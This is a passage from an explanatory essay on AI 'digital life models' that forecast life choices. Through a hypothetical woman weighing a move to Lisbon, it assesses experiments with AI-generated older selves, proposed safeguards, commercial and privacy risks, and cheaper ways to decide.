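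Meeting a single older self seems to have at least doubled the share who switched to that option, but the evidence is weak. The first row compares seven people out of 38 with three out of 37. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report p-values of 0.068 and 0.054 for the first two rows, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the older self had no effect. Those values may be too low, because the test that reproduces the paper's p-values for the last two rows gives about 0.17 for the first. The paper also gives two different control figures for switching to B, 5.3 per cent and 2.7 per cent. The results for people who met two or three older selves are statistically stronger.

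The experiment measured persuasion by recording which option people preferred shortly after the conversation. It did not follow what they went on to do or whether they were glad they had done it. The older selves were also designed to show how each choice could turn out well, so Ana would have met a contented teacher and a contented accountant, but no older self who had come home after a year.

The control group makes the results harder to interpret. People in it could move on whenever they felt ready, so some of the extra switching in the other groups may have come from spending longer on the decision. Nobody suggested a specific third option to them either, so the result for option C shows that people will take up an attractive suggestion, but not that the suggestion was good or had to come from an AI system. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist quoted by Science News, points out that companies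 can lure people to worse options because they are shiny and new. He would have liked the control group to talk to a real person.

Meeting an older self did no more than thinking alone to reduce people's conflict about the decision, increase their sense of control, or make them feel closer to their future selves. People who met only the older self from option B felt less conflicted afterwards, even though they had heard just one side. Feeling clearer is therefore not a reliable sign that Ana has heard enough.

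### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Register and colleagues want a digital life model to encourage exploration instead of making recommendations. It would show several futures with rough likelihoods, state its assumptions, set out the trade-offs without resolving them, and prompt the user to reflect. Experiments so far only partly support these safeguards.

Showing several futures is probably better than showing one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend it as the default, because a company could use a single older self to steer people. Showing several still influences decisions, though. Among people who met both older selves, eight of 38 switched to option A and five to option B. Two happy stories treat Lisbon and Leeds equally but leave out how either could go wrong, so a fairer set would include a bad outcome for each city and indicate how likely it was.

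Warnings about uncertainty may not do much by themselves. Luettgau and colleagues told participants that their advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution, but three-quarters of those with a problem to discuss followed it anyway. Every group got the warning, so the study couldn't measure its effect, and it may have stopped some people from following the advice. Giving some of the chatbots extra safety instructions slightly reduced how much advice they gave, but not the share of people who followed it.

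A range could work better than a general warning because it applies to the specific decision. Ana's two ranges overlap so much that she can see Leeds might turn out better. But she might still remember only that 7.4 is higher than 6.9. Researchers could test this by showing some people only the two scores and others the ranges too, then giving everyone a strong new reason to choose the lower-scoring option. If the ranges help people weigh the forecast, people who saw them should be more likely to reconsider.

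Prompts to reflect also need testing on people. *Staying with the Uncertainty* proposes three ways for an AI adviser to avoid settling a moral question too early: offering more perspectives, keeping conflicts between values in view, and asking the person to reflect on their own thinking. But its experiment uses a second language model to play the person seeking advice, so it can't show whether the prompts would help Ana.

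Science News describes a more demanding chatbot that Ruth Chang is developing, with exercises that take hours. Users examine whether the decision is really hard and work through how each option might turn out well or badly. They then consider whether they can commit to one option, and may conclude that they should wait. This would leave more of the choice with Ana than a score does, but anyone who wants a quick answer can get one from an ordinary chatbot.

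Ji sets three requirements for AI systems involved in decisions like Ana's:

- **Existential honesty** means admitting the limits of prediction. A forecast would tell Ana that it can't settle what she will come to care about.
- **Ecological rationality** means fitting guidance to people's actual circumstances. Advice to resign should depend on whether Ana has savings and somewhere to live if the plan fails.
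- **Counterfactual reparation** means acknowledging the alternatives a person lost, and repairing the loss, when an AI-guided path fails. For instance, a company whose system had urged Ana to move might pay for the training she needed to return to accountancy.

The first is easy to satisfy with a sentence that users ignore. The second can conflict with the aim of widening people's choices. Science News reports preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people on higher incomes to dream big, and those on lower incomes to take fewer risks and focus on short-term stability. That may be sensible, because a failed plan hurts someone without savings more, but it could discourage poorer people from plans that would have worked. The third requires someone to decide when a forecast has failed. Even if Ana is unhappy in Lisbon, she might have been unhappier in Leeds, so compensation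 would have to depend on something observable, such as whether the company hid the uncertainty or exaggerated its record.

A developer could also meet all six design conditions that Earp and others propose for personalised moral advisers and still find that most users do whatever the system favours. The developer can test for this by checking whether users change their minds when the reasons behind a forecast no longer apply, as Ana should if the school in Lisbon turns out to have much longer hours.

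### Who runs the system?

Safeguards also depend on who controls the forecast. Register and colleagues describe three possibilities. Ana could build a simple model herself for private reflection, adapt a freely available model on her own computer, or hand her data to a company that runs everything. They consider the third the riskiest and expect it to become the norm unless people organise to support the others.

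A company that makes money from Ana's decision has a reason to influence it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a career counselling app that partners with certain employers and shows users more vivid versions of their older selves in those employers' careers. A user would find this hard to notice, because the persuasion would come from her own ageing face and voice. She also wouldn't know what other users saw.

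Some companies already give life advice while having a financial stake in the result. *Why an AI health coach won't solve the world's chronic disease problems*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes Vitality, which makes behaviour-change platforms for health and life insurance. Vitality calls itself an "active life partner" and aims to improve both its customers' wellbeing and its own profits. These aims are compatible when a customer takes up running, but they could conflict if she would be happier in a more dangerous job.

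A detailed forecast also needs a lot of private information. Register and colleagues expect digital life models to require unprecedented access to people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Ana's data might include messages about hating her job, which she wouldn't want her firm to see. It might also include messages about her sister's difficult year, which aren't only hers to share. Running the model on her own computer would make leaks and commercial use less likely, though the model might be less capable.

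People may not notice how much they reveal to a chatbot. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants shared more personal details as the days went on, and the number rose faster among those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But that group didn't report disclosing more than the others did. When Ana signs a consent form on the first day, she can't know what she will have revealed by the fifth.

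Even a company with good intentions might nudge people towards conventional lives. Register and colleagues warn that training data tend to reflect common ideas of success, such as promotion, financial security and a traditional family. Similarly, most of the language models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested overrated education, so such a model might suggest a master's degree in Leeds as a third option for Ana.

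AI can also widen people's choices. In the experiment with older selves, a fifth of those offered Option C preferred it to both of their own ideas. But the system built Option C from the kind of options each person already had and the goals they had described. For someone choosing between medicine and engineering, becoming a bioengineering professor is a new option, but still a conventional one. To find out whether forecasts make lives more alike, researchers would have to compare the range of choices that many users make with and without them.

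### Cheaper ways to find out

Ana could write down her own forecast before she looks at the system's, with a score and a range for each city, her reasons, and what would change her mind. Once she has seen the system's score of 7.4, she may find it hard to know what she would have guessed. Comparing the two forecasts would also show her where they differ, which is more useful than the score alone. If they differ because the system's forecast is based on her making friends quickly, she can judge for herself how likely that is.

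The experiment with older selves somewhat supports this approach, because people who only thought about their decision gained as much on the psychological measures as people who met an avatar. Writing might work better than unstructured thought, especially if Ana also describes an ordinary Tuesday in each city. The football fans did something similar when they described the days after a match. Neither exercise gives her new facts about Lisbon, however.

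For those, Ana can talk to several people who have made the move, including some who came back. Adrian Camilleri, a behavioural scientist quoted by Science News, warns that like-minded people may not show someone all the possibilities, and thinks AI can help by offering unusual or contrary advice. She could prepare to talk to teachers in Lisbon by asking a chatbot for questions she hasn't considered.

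A trial would give her some experience of the life itself, which neither a forecast nor a conversation can. She could also test the two changes separately, by helping in a classroom in Leeds and by working remotely as an accountant from Lisbon for a month. If she loves the classroom but is lonely in Lisbon, she may want to change careers without moving.

Her original table can show what a trial might be worth. It gave Lisbon an even chance of a life worth 9, and the other Lisbon outcomes average 4.6, so moving was worth 6.8 and staying 6.2. Suppose a trial correctly indicates 75 per cent of the time whether she would get the good outcome, and she moves only if it goes well. The expected value of trying first is then:

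$$0.5 \times (0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 4.6) + 0.5 \times 6.2 = 7.05$$

That is 0.25 points better than moving straight away, before subtracting the cost of the trial. With these numbers, a trial that was right less than about 64 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because Lisbon would still look better after a bad month and she would move anyway. Likewise, a forecast can improve her choice only if it is reliable enough to change it.

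A short trial could easily give the wrong impression. A month in spring might capture only the excitement of arriving, like the honeymoon period in a new job. A classroom helper also doesn't have to mark 30 exercise books or face angry parents. Ana could make the trial more informative by going in February, shadowing a teacher for whole days and spending her evenings as a resident would. But even a good trial can't show her how several years of teaching would change what she values.

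People can also drift into a major change through a series of reversible steps. If Ana extends her one-month stay in Lisbon to three months, then sublets her flat and accepts a part-time post, she may have moved without deciding to. She can guard against this by setting a date for the decision before she leaves and writing down what would make her stay or return home.
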